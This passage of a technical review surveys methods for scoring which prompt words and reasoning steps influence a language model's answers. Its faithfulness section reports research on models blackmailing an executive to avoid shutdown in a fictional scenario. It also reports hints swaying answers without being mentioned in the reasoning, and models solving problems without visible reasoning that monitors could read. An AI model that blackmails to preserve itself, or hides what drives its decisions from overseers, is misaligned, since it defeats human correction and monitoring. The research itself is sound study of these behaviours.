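No one seems to have directly replicated Wu and colleagues' comparison on a larger model. Two later studies instead compare good reasoning with bad, and both find that bad reasoning has a weaker link to the question.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on Your Question!*, studied questions that a model answers correctly when asked directly but gets wrong after writing a chain of thought. One example asks what kind of status the bald eagle is given. The model's direct answer was "protection", but when it wrote out its reasoning, it described the eagle as a symbol of America and chose "america". The researchers applied integrated gradients to the attention weights connecting the question to the reasoning in Llama2-13B and Baichuan2-13B, which measures the influence that Wu and colleagues' scores leave out. The integrated-gradients scores were lower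 when the reasoning drifted away from the question, and the gap was largest around the 15th layer. To get correct reasoning for comparison, the researchers had given the model the right answer as a hint. To check whether the hint alone could explain the gap, they also used it on questions the model already reasoned about correctly, and the difference there was smaller.

They also added noise to the model's internal vectors and measured how much the probability of its answer fell. Noise in the first attention layer at the positions of the question and its options had a large effect when the model answered correctly, and a small effect when its answer drifted away from correct reasoning. This intervention is evidence about the mechanism because it shows which internal components the answer depended on, though not what they calculated.

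Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, used a relative measure on reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each generated token, they rescaled the scores of the earlier tokens to sum to one, so an overall drop in the scores can't affect the result. In the early layers, correct responses kept a visible connection to the question, while wrong responses relied mostly on the text the model had just written. However, they averaged the scores over the tokens in each passage. If wrong responses tend to be longer, the question's average share will fall for that reason alone.

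Xu and colleagues followed these scores of information use with an intervention. As the model wrote, they raised its early-layer attention to the question and earlier reasoning whenever that attention fell below a minimum. They also carried information from one reasoning step to the next in the late layers. Accuracy improved on mathematics, science and coding problems. This supports the idea that lost connections cause some errors but doesn't prove it, because strengthening a connection could help even if its weakness didn't cause the original errors.

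### Which expressions in a worked example help

*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scores the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. It computes a Shapley value for each mathematical expression, such as "12/2=6" in "Half of twelve cans of sprinkles is 12/2=6 cans", by removing different sets of expressions and leaving the rest of the example in place. It then averages the values over many test problems.

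The paper's formula, as printed, sets the target to the average log-probability of the answer's tokens if the answer is correct, and to zero if it is wrong. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a correct answer can't score higher than a wrong one. An expression that turned a wrong answer into a correct one with an average log-probability of −0.2 would lower the target from 0 to −0.2, and so appear harmful. The software probably uses a positive measure of confidence, since the results are mostly in the expected direction, but the formula needs correcting before anyone reuses it.

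To save computation, Xin and colleagues sample a limited number of sets of each size. On an example with eight expressions, the estimated Shapley values had an error of 62% with up to 5 samples per size, 45% with 15 and 12% with 25. Sampling saves very little computation on such a short example, which has only 256 possible sets. By a rough calculation, the version with 15 samples already evaluates nearly all of them, so computing the values exactly would take about the same number of runs. Sampling is more useful for longer examples.

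Xin and colleagues then counted the expressions with positive average values in each prompt and checked whether this count predicted the model's accuracy. The average correlations over five mathematics datasets and prompts with one, two or four worked examples were:

| Model | Number of positive expressions | Total number of expressions | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
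| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.33 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

The count of positive expressions predicted accuracy better on average than the count of all expressions, but its correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.63 to 0.82, and 8 of the 45 were negative. With one worked example on GSM8K, the count of all expressions predicted the accuracy of the two LLaMA models just as well (correlations of 0.76 and 0.71, against 0.76 and 0.70 for positive expressions). Many of the correlations are also imprecise. The tests with four worked examples used only 13 different prompts, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant.

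Xin and colleagues tested the scores more directly by editing the expressions with the highest and lowest scores. They removed the expressions, replaced them with dots, or introduced errors. One edit changed "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6", and another changed it to "4 + 7 = 11". Accuracy was nearly always lower after editing the high-scoring expression than after editing the low-scoring one. But some edits did little harm, including some that made the arithmetic wrong. The model may therefore have used the example partly as a pattern for setting out a solution, which doesn't require correct arithmetic.

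All of this evidence is about which information in the prompt a model uses. Xin and colleagues' method measures only how changes to the examples affect the output, although they describe it as explaining the mechanism of chain-of-thought reasoning. It doesn't show whether a model copied the format, learned a procedure from the examples, or became more likely to write out its own working.

### How label words carry information

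*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) goes further toward a mechanism, though it studies text classification rather than multi-step reasoning. A prompt contains one worked example per class, such as a review followed by the label "Positive", and then a new text to classify. The paper examines how information from the examples reaches the position where the model writes the new label.

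Wang and colleagues scored each attention weight by multiplying it by the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. In GPT2-XL's early layers, connections from the text of an example to its label word had high scores. In the deep layers, the highest scores were for connections from the label words to the final position. They proposed that information about each example first gathers in its label word, and that the model later uses it to choose an answer.

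The researchers tested the early part of this account by blocking attention from the label words to the preceding text. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the model's predictions substantially. Blocking it in the last five layers had little effect, as did blocking attention from randomly chosen words. The tests also included GPT-J, a larger model. Because the researchers changed a specific internal connection and observed the result, these tests provide evidence about the mechanism.

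The evidence for the later part is weaker. In the deep layers, the amount of attention to each label word predicted which label the model would choose, with a score close to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a correlation, so the attention could reflect a choice the model had already made in earlier layers. Some further support comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues replaced the full examples with the stored internal vectors of their label words. The model ran 1.8 times faster and performed only slightly worse, so these vectors must contain much of what the model needs from the examples.

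*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) used similar scores to compare how strongly names and descriptions in a multiple-choice question influence the position where the model writes its answer. It studied Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Without an intervention, such a comparison can only show which information the model uses.

### Why most failures of Qwen3 didn't qualify

Tan and colleagues used contrastive scores to study failures on four benchmarks. For the three that cover instruction following, mathematics and coding, they mainly tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with extended reasoning off. For the fourth, GAIA2, they tested Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning on. GAIA2 tasks require a model to use software tools, and the prompts average more than 12,000 tokens.

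Four large language models each proposed the first token at which a response went wrong, and people checked each token that at least two of them proposed. For the alternative token, the researchers chose the highest-ranked of the model's ten most probable tokens that would put the response back on a correct path. If none would, they tried the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model, and if that failed too, they chose a token by hand.

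| | Instruction following | Tool use | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Excluded: the response never ended | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Excluded: no clear first wrong token | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Excluded: no valid alternative token | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Excluded: logit difference too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Qualified for analysis | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |

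The published percentages don't add up exactly to 100. The main obstacle was finding an alternative token that led to a correct response. If a model can't solve a problem, changing one token usually won't help. The failures that qualified are therefore mostly ones where the model could have succeeded but made an error at one point. They may not represent failures in general, and errors that build up over many steps are especially likely to be missing.

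The exact choice of alternative seems to matter less. For each of 12 failures, Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible alternatives. On average, about 7.5 of the ten words that most favored the error stayed the same.

### Relevant words with too little weight

Most of the qualifying failures on instruction following, tool use and coding had a visible explanation in the scores over the prompt. Most often, a relevant word had too little influence. Of 20 instruction-following failures, 14 had only this problem. In another 5, the model also gave too much weight to irrelevant words, and in the remaining one, that was the only problem.

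In one example, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The scores compared the comma with the alternative "and", so a word that discouraged the comma should have had a negative score. The word "commas" in the instruction did not have a negative score in Qwen3-0.6B, but it had a clearly negative one in Qwen3-4B.

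Whether a word has "too little" weight depends on people's judgment of how much it should have had. Before discussing the definitions, two annotators agreed on the type of failure in only 39% of instruction-following cases, 40% of mathematics cases and 58% of coding cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 83% of 24 coding cases. Explaining a failure by low weight is also partly circular, because if a model breaks a rule, the words stating the rule can't have had enough influence to prevent the error. Scoring responses in which the same model obeyed the rule would show whether the low weight is specific to failures.

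The finding shows what information the model used, but not why the instruction had so little effect. The model might have failed to connect the word "commas" with the punctuation mark, or it might have made the connection but given more weight to the usual rhythm of the sentence.

### "First" instead of "«"

In another case, the scores over the prompt did not explain the error. The prompt contained a request for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, followed by the instruction "First repeat the request above word for word" and an instruction to answer after that. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First" where it should have started its answer with "«". The logit difference was 5.25, so the model assigned "First" about 190 times the probability of "«".

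The word "First" in the prompt had a large positive score, as expected. But "«" and "brackets" had substantial negative scores, so the model hadn't ignored the relevant words. Tan and colleagues therefore built an attribution graph, a diagram of estimated influences between the model's internal states from layer to layer. The influences of "First" and "«" grew at similar rates until layer 16, where the influence of "«" jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". "First" then made large contributions in layers 18, 20 and 23, and "«" did so in layers 22 and 24, but "First" contributed more in total.

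The model may simply have kept copying, since "First" is the next word in the prompt after the repeated request. The graph fits this explanation but is itself an untested hypothesis about the mechanism. Tan and colleagues calculated it using AttnLRP, the relevance method they used for the prompt scores, and didn't change any internal states to see whether the output would change.

Neither the prompt scores nor the graphs explained a substantial share of the mathematics failures. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the graphs' coarseness, since each node combines about a thousand numbers into one and could easily hide a step of arithmetic. In one failure, most of the support for the wrong token came from the beginning-of-sequence token and very little from the reasoning, which they interpret as a bias built into the model. They may be right, but the beginning-of-sequence token contains no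 information about the problem, so its large score doesn't show what the bias is or how it arose.

They also looked for distinct types of failure in the graphs of 23 cases that the prompt scores hadn't explained. Grouping the cases by how influence built up across the layers produced completely different groups than grouping them by where the influence came from. The averages were more regular, with influence from the rest of the text relatively strongest in the middle layers and the largest changes usually in the last six to eight. These patterns may help researchers decide where to intervene, but they are estimates from the same backward calculation.

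### Changes with model size and training

Tan and colleagues tested the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on cases where Qwen3-0.6B had failed to follow instructions. The larger models usually ranked the correct token higher, and the total scores of the instruction, the rest of the request and the response so far all shifted toward that token. Where the larger models still failed, the scores were nearly the same at every size. They take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons.

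That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The scores are meant to explain the logit difference, so they should change when it does. The choice of cases also favors the larger models. Qwen3-0.6B had failed every case, so even an equally weak model that made different mistakes would get some of them right. A fairer test would include questions that Qwen3-0.6B answered correctly and check whether the instruction's share of the scores increased.

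The training study has the same limitation. It followed failures of Olmo-3-7B-Think from step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. The preference for the wrong token generally weakened as training continued. The largest change in the scores came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and another came between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both came mainly from the request and the response so far, while the instruction's scores shifted more gradually toward the correct token. Later training on preferred and rejected responses moved the scores of all three further toward the correct token, and a final stage of reinforcement learning changed them less.

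These results show that the prompt's estimated influence on the chosen tokens changed during training. They don't show whether the model learned a general way to follow instructions or many separate habits, such as avoiding commas when a prompt forbids them. Testing the same checkpoints on new kinds of instruction would help distinguish these possibilities in the model's behavior, but finding what changed inside the model would require intervening on the model itself.

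## Scores for the steps of written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, each step is first an output and then an input. Suppose a model answers the pens problem like this:

> Step 1. Each box holds 4 pens, so multiply.
> Step 2. 3 × 4 = 12.
> Step 3. 12 − 5 = 7.
> Answer: 7

Deleting step 1 and keeping the rest hardly changes the probability of the final "7", because step 3 already contains the result, so a score for the answer alone would make step 1 look useless. But if the model had never written step 1, it might have added 3 and 4, which would have changed steps 2 and 3. Step 1 affects the answer through the later steps, and a score that holds those steps fixed misses this effect.

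One can ask three separate things about step 1:

- How much does it affect this answer, with the rest of the text as it stands?
- How much does it affect the later steps of this text?
- How does it affect the range of texts the model might have written?

Here it barely affects the answer as it stands and makes step 2 more probable. Its effect on what else the model might have written depends on how often the model would have multiplied anyway.

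Most of the earlier methods measure only a step's effect on the existing answer. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* criticizes leave-one-out for underrating steps that act indirectly, and uses integrated gradients instead. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 30% to 40% of the passages accounted for 80% of the total score. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out both capture a step's effect on the model's internal vectors at later positions, but neither these methods nor FlashTrace let the words of the later steps change.

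Deletion also gives low scores to repeated information. To address this, Gao (2023) used Shapley values in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, scoring only the numbers in the reasoning to limit computation. The method varies the order in which the numbers are revealed but keeps their positions in the text, which partly answers a reader's objection that Shapley values assume units can arrive in any order, while order matters in text. The objection is stronger if an early number determined a later one, because Shapley values may then split the credit between them and hide that one produced the other.

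### Resampling the rest of the text

To find out what else a model might have written, one has to let it write. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, with an average of 144 sentences, and scored a sentence as follows:

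1. Cut the response just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Keep only the continuations that start with a sentence of different meaning, according to a program that measures similarity.
3. Cut the response just after the sentence and again let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

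$$D = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that end in answer $a$ without the sentence, and $q(a)$ is the share with it. If the shares of two answers are 20% and 80% without the sentence and 70% and 30% with it, the score is 0.53. A score of zero means the sentence made no difference to the answers.

One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13 the model began converting the number to decimal, and from there the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 doesn't detect this effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet and still gets the answer wrong. The same difference appeared across the 20 responses,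 where calculations had the highest scores with forced answers but scored lower than plans and expressions of doubt with resampling.

The KL divergence is never negative, so a sentence that fixes a solution can get the same score as one that ruins it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a signed measure, the advantage. This is the probability that the model reaches a given answer when it continues from just after the step, minus the probability when it continues from just before. One geometry solution contains two similar remarks, the first about a possible error in the problem setup and the second about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The first had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the response's final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

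Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they could be 95% confident that it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B without extended reasoning, 1.8% of steps qualified. When other language models were asked to find these steps by reading the text, the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on incorrect responses, but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones. An analyst who reads a correct solution and picks out the step that seems to have mattered will therefore probably be wrong.

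A necessary step can have an advantage of zero. If a model always writes "3 × 4 = 12" or something equivalent, the probability of "7" is the same before and after that step, even if the model couldn't solve the problem without it. Du and colleagues point this out, but it weakens one of their conclusions. Extended reasoning increased the share of responses that already had a high chance of success at the first step from 24% to 61%, and they infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. However, the chance of success at the first step depends on all the reasoning that the model is about to write, so a model that needs 200 steps and reliably gets them right would also have a high chance of success at the first one.

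Resampling can also underrate a step because the model may write it later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until a sentence's content stayed out of the text, and compared answers only in the continuations where it never returned. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI agent about to be shut down can blackmail the executive responsible. Some responses said the agent's survival came first. Such statements disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

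Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other responses had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that position had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. So if pasting foreign text into a model's reasoning changes nothing, that result may reveal little about how much the model depends on its own text.

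All this takes a lot of computation. Sampling 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences produces 14,400 in total. If each is half as long as the average response of 4,200 tokens, scoring one response takes about 30 million tokens.

### AttriCoT: a score for every pair of steps

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid generating any new text. Their method, AttriCoT, keeps the response as written and measures how each part of it affects the probability of each later part:

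1. Split the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences or steps.
2. Delete one unit and run the model once on the remaining text. This single forward pass gives the log-probability of every token that follows the gap.
3. Average the log-probabilities within each later step, so that long steps don't dominate.
4. Repeat for every unit, then fit a linear formula for each step.

For step $t$, the formula is

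$$\overline{\log P}(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau)$$

where $x_s$ is a unit of the prompt, $y_\tau$ is an earlier step, and $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores.

The default version makes one deletion per unit, which gives as many distinct measurements as unknowns. Without a penalty, the regression therefore fits perfectly, and each weight equals a leave-one-out score. For example, if step 3 has an average log-probability of −0.2 in the full text and −1.0 without step 2, then $\beta_{2,3} = 0.8$. The weights can differ from leave-one-out scores only if the analyst adds a penalty or further deletions, such as the pairs of units deleted in a variant called AttriCoT-2x.

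Together the scores form a matrix. For the pens response it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Deleted unit | Effect on step 1 | Effect on step 2 | Effect on step 3 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mia has 3 boxes with 4 pens in each." | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| "She gives away 5 pens." | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Step 1 (multiply) | – | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 (3 × 4 = 12) | – | – | 0.8 | 0.1 |
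| Step 3 (12 − 5 = 7) | – | – | – | 2.0 |

Each column lists what one step depended on, and each row lists what one unit influenced. An explanation of the answer alone would contain only the last column, where step 3 gets nearly all the credit. The other columns connect step 3 to step 2, step 2 to step 1, and step 1 to the first sentence of the problem.

The scores along this chain can't be multiplied to get the total effect of step 1 on the answer. Each equation's inputs record whether a step is present, while its output is a log-probability, so the output of one equation can't serve as the input of the next. A score also applies only to the exact wording of a step. If step 2 has six tokens, an average drop of 0.6 in log-probability per token makes that string about 37 times less probable ($e^{3.6}$), but the model might still do the same multiplication in other words. Learning how often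 it would do so requires resampling.

The advantage is speed. A 144-step response to a five-sentence prompt needs 150 forward passes, including one for the full text, and no generation.

Bogdan and colleagues also use a similar method that blocks attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. On average, its scores correlated at 0.20 with their resampling scores for the same pairs of sentences, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and also includes indirect effects. Still, the correlations are too low for one method to replace the other.

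### How AttriCoT did in deletion tests

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT with deletion curves for every step of the response, not only the answer. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the step's log-probability fell. They report the area under the curve of these decreases, so a larger area is better here. The comparison covers four reasoning models on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic).

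Each cell gives the results for AttriCoT, the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*, and the best ranking by a language model asked which units mattered, in that order. Wei and colleagues ran the *Thought Anchors* method with and without a logarithm. The table uses the version without it, which did better.

| Dataset | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
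| GSM8K | 231 / 196 / 136 | 217 / 182 / 154 | 139 / 123 / 62 | 167 / 161 / 72 |
| MATH500 | 266 / 235 / 181 | 256 / 221 / 170 | 98 / 84 / 52 | 148 / 134 / 83 |
| MMLU-Pro | 254 / 223 / 166 | 264 / 228 / 178 | 132 / 119 / 62 | 140 / 128 / 67 |
| GPQA | 167 / 149 / 119 | 203 / 176 / 119 | 65 / 54 / 43 | 85 / 70 / 39 |
| ZebraLogic | 277 / 274 / 211 | 348 / 335 / 168 | 174 / 174 / 103 | 292 / 292 / 156 |

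AttriCoT beat the *Thought Anchors* method in 19 of the 20 comparisons, though the two were nearly equal on ZebraLogic. AttriCoT-2x takes twice as many passes but did little better. For example, it raised the result for DS-Llama-8B on GSM8K from 231 to 232.

Rankings produced by the models themselves did much worse. DS-Llama-8B scored 89 when it ranked the units behind its own steps, and 107 when the prompt included a worked example. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, scored 96 without the example and 136 with it on the same responses. This is further evidence that self-reports are a poor substitute for measuring changes in the output.

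Part of AttriCoT's lead over the *Thought Anchors* method comes from the choice of test. AttriCoT ranks units by how much the log-probability of a step falls without them, which is also what the test measures. *Thought Anchors* ranks them by how much the model's predictions change overall, including changes in the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write. At the first point on the curve, where one unit is removed, no ranking can beat a leave-one-out ranking. The test does show that a ranking from single deletions still works when many units are removed, which wasn't guaranteed.

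Wei and colleagues also found in the matrices that the prompt's influence tended to be high at the start of a response, fall, and then rise again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. They suggest that the models return to the question at that point to check an answer they have already reached. One can test this by finding out whether the answer settles before the prompt's influence rises again.

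### Where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut a response after each sentence, close the reasoning, and add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to force an answer. At each cut, they record the answer and the model's confidence, which is the probability of the answer's most likely first token. The sentence with the largest rise in confidence marks the commitment boundary, the point where the answer settles.

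For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump in confidence in a typical response was 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Confidence was mostly close to either its level without any reasoning or its final level. In many responses, the model was confident in at least one other answer before it reached the final one.

The point at which the answer settled varied more between model families than between tasks. Gemma-4-26B's answer often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, while gpt-oss-20b's took 43% to 68%. For Qwen3-14B, the best evidence comes from a classifier that read the model's internal vectors and stopped the reasoning once the answer had settled. On MATH-500, it saved a median of 48% of the tokens and rarely stopped too early, so Qwen3-14B's answer usually settled in about the first half of its reasoning.

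Scalena and colleagues checked the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. They added or subtracted up to 5 from randomly selected numbers, then forced the model to give a new answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer preserved: changes before the boundary | Answer preserved: changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
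| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the reasoning after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. But the comparison is uneven. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had only the damaged text. When they changed numbers after the boundary, the model still had the intact first part, which was enough to produce the answer. A more even test would damage the first part and keep the rest, though the later text would then often contain the answer.

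The 72% also counts against the strongest version of their conclusion, that the later text has no influence. Changing half of the numbers in that text changed the answer in the other 28% of runs. The later reasoning seems to add little when it agrees with the earlier part, but it can still change the answer when it disagrees.

The results also depend on the choice of responses. Scalena and colleagues excluded a response if the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or if reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These exclusions make sense for locating the point where reasoning helps, but they guarantee that confidence rises by at least 0.5 over every remaining response, although not necessarily in a single jump. They also leave out easy questions, where the answer may be settled before the first sentence, so the share of superfluous reasoning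 could be higher in everyday use. They should also remove most of the responses in which reasoning led the model to a wrong answer.

### What forced answers and fixed text leave out

A forced answer shows the answer the model would give if it stopped at that point, which isn't always the one it would give if it continued. In the hexadecimal problem, sentence 13 led the model toward the right answer, but a forced answer would reflect this only after the calculation. The jump in confidence may therefore come well after the step that led to the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that a large jump in an answer's probability can mark when the answer becomes fixed rather than what caused it, since the model can often work out the same answer from the text before the jump.

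Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating. They also take only the most probable answer at each cut, so a rival answer can become much more probable without showing up as a change. They warn against treating the later reasoning as useless, since it could help with follow-up questions or be useful in training.

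The test can miss the value of steps such as rechecking. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so it looks superfluous in any response that was already correct, but rechecking could fix a response that contained a mistake. Measuring its value would require including responses in which the model was confident in a wrong answer and then corrected it after checking.

AttriCoT has the usual weaknesses of leave-one-out, such as giving low scores to a result that the reasoning states twice. Its scores also apply to only one response, as with other methods that keep the text fixed. They can explain why a particular sentence followed from the ones before it, but the model's next response to the same question might reach the answer through different steps.

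### Is the written reasoning faithful?

Written reasoning could be faithful in the sense that its steps influence the answer, or in the sense that they accurately describe the computation inside the model. Step scores provide evidence about influence, but a step can change the answer and still poorly describe how the model reached it.

Gao tested the influence of single numbers in 2023. He changed a random number in GPT-4's working by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer on 68% of the school mathematics problems it had originally solved, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. The figure for GPT-4 was 65% even on problems it couldn't solve without written reasoning, which suggests that it wasn't just relying on answers it already knew. GPT-4 may have treated the changed number as a typo, as a reader suggested, or it may have done some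 of the arithmetic internally. The results are consistent with both explanations. The planted error is also text that the model didn't write, and Macar and colleagues found that such text has unusually weak effects.

Hints give clearer evidence that written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. The model sided with the writer in 37% of cases without a hint, and in 95% when the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. So in most of the hinted responses, the answer was nearly certain from the start, and no single step of the reasoning changed that.

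Macar and colleagues found that a hint can also affect a model's answer through its written reasoning. They collected 40 responses in which a model gave a wrong answer suggested by a hint, without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of each response into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning", since the hint seems to bias many small choices instead of producing one false statement. The gradual increase doesn't by itself isolate the hint's effect, because copying more of any response that ends in a wrong answer would tend to produce that answer. But the model also used the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

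They saw something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name. Models almost never mention an applicant's race or gender in such reasoning, but the name affected which arguments appeared, such as whether the applicant was overqualified. In a regression, differences in these arguments accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men, averaged over eight résumés. This is a correlation, and the role of the arguments was statistically significant for only five of the résumés. If the finding holds up, every sentence in the reasoning could be true and affect the decision without showing a reader that the name mattered.

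The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did this on problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Step scores can't cover such work because there are no written steps to delete or resample.

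## Why scores for an answer do not identify the computation

Suppose that a model decides on loans, and that a prompt contains two sentences in the applicant's favor. One says that she has a steady job, and the other says that a relative will guarantee the loan. One model approves the loan if either condition holds, while another approves it only if both do. Let the target be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

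| Sentences in the prompt | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Job only | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one model approves a loan if the prompt contains either of two sentences, and a second model approves it only if the prompt contains both. Shapley values average each sentence's effect over the orders in which the sentences can be added. In the first model, the sentence added first raises the target from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. In the second model, the target rises to 1 only when the second sentence is added. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders, so both sentences have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models. But if one sentence says that a relative is backing the loan, and the relative withdraws, the first model still approves the loan and the second refuses it.

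Integrated gradients gives the same result. It needs functions that are also defined between 0 and 1, so we can use $\min(a+b,\,1)$ and $\max(a+b-1,\,0)$, which match the table at all four corners. On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$. The first function's slope with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterward, while the second's is 0 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 afterward. Both slopes average 0.5 along the path, so every score is 0.5.

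These scores still rule out some computations. A model that refuses when given neither sentence and approves when given both could also rely on the job alone or the guarantor alone. Those rules have Shapley values of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so a score of 0.5 for each sentence excludes them.

Leave-one-out scores do separate the two loan rules, since they are $(0,0)$ if either sentence is enough and $(1,1)$ if both are needed. With three inputs, though, they are the same for "at least one of three" and "at least two of three", because removing a single input never changes the output under either rule. Interaction methods can also separate the two loan rules, which are written as $a + b - ab$ and $ab$.

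### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that failures like this extend beyond special examples. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity is the additivity property of Shapley values plus scaling, which means that doubling a model's output doubles its attribution scores.

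The theorem concerns an analyst who uses a feature's score to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near the input. For example, would a slightly higher income raise or lower this applicant's chance of approval? Let the sensitivity be the probability of recognizing a model where it would raise the chance, and the specificity the probability of recognizing one where it would not, each taken for the worst case among the possible models. Then for any way of reading the score,

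$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Random guessing already achieves a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1. For example, someone who ignores the score and answers "raise" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the input and another way farther away. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. The theorem also assumes that the reference lies at least partly outside the neighborhood the analyst is asking about.

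A short construction shows what completeness and linearity contribute. Take any model $f$, and let $x_j$ and $x'_j$ be the values of feature $j$ in the input and the reference, respectively. Choose a function $g$ that depends only on feature $j$ and equals zero near $x_j$ and some number $c$ at $x'_j$.

1. The total to be divided for $g$ is $g(x_j) - g(x'_j) = -c$. With the usual extra rule that an unused feature scores zero, completeness gives all of it to feature $j$.
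2. By linearity, the score of feature $j$ in the combined model $f + g$ is its score in $f$ minus $c$.
3. Near the input, $f$ and $f + g$ are identical. Since $c$ can be any number, the score can be too.

A model with any given score can therefore behave in any way near the input. Whatever an analyst concludes from a score, the conclusion is wrong for some model with that score.

In the loan example, suppose the model uses only income and the reference income is zero. If the approval probability is 0.2 at zero and 0.7 at the applicant's \$50,000, income's score is 0.5. The probability at \$55,000 could be 0.8 or 0.6 without changing that score.

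The theorem shows only that bad cases exist, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that many methods with plausible explanations have also failed in practice.

### How far the theorem reaches

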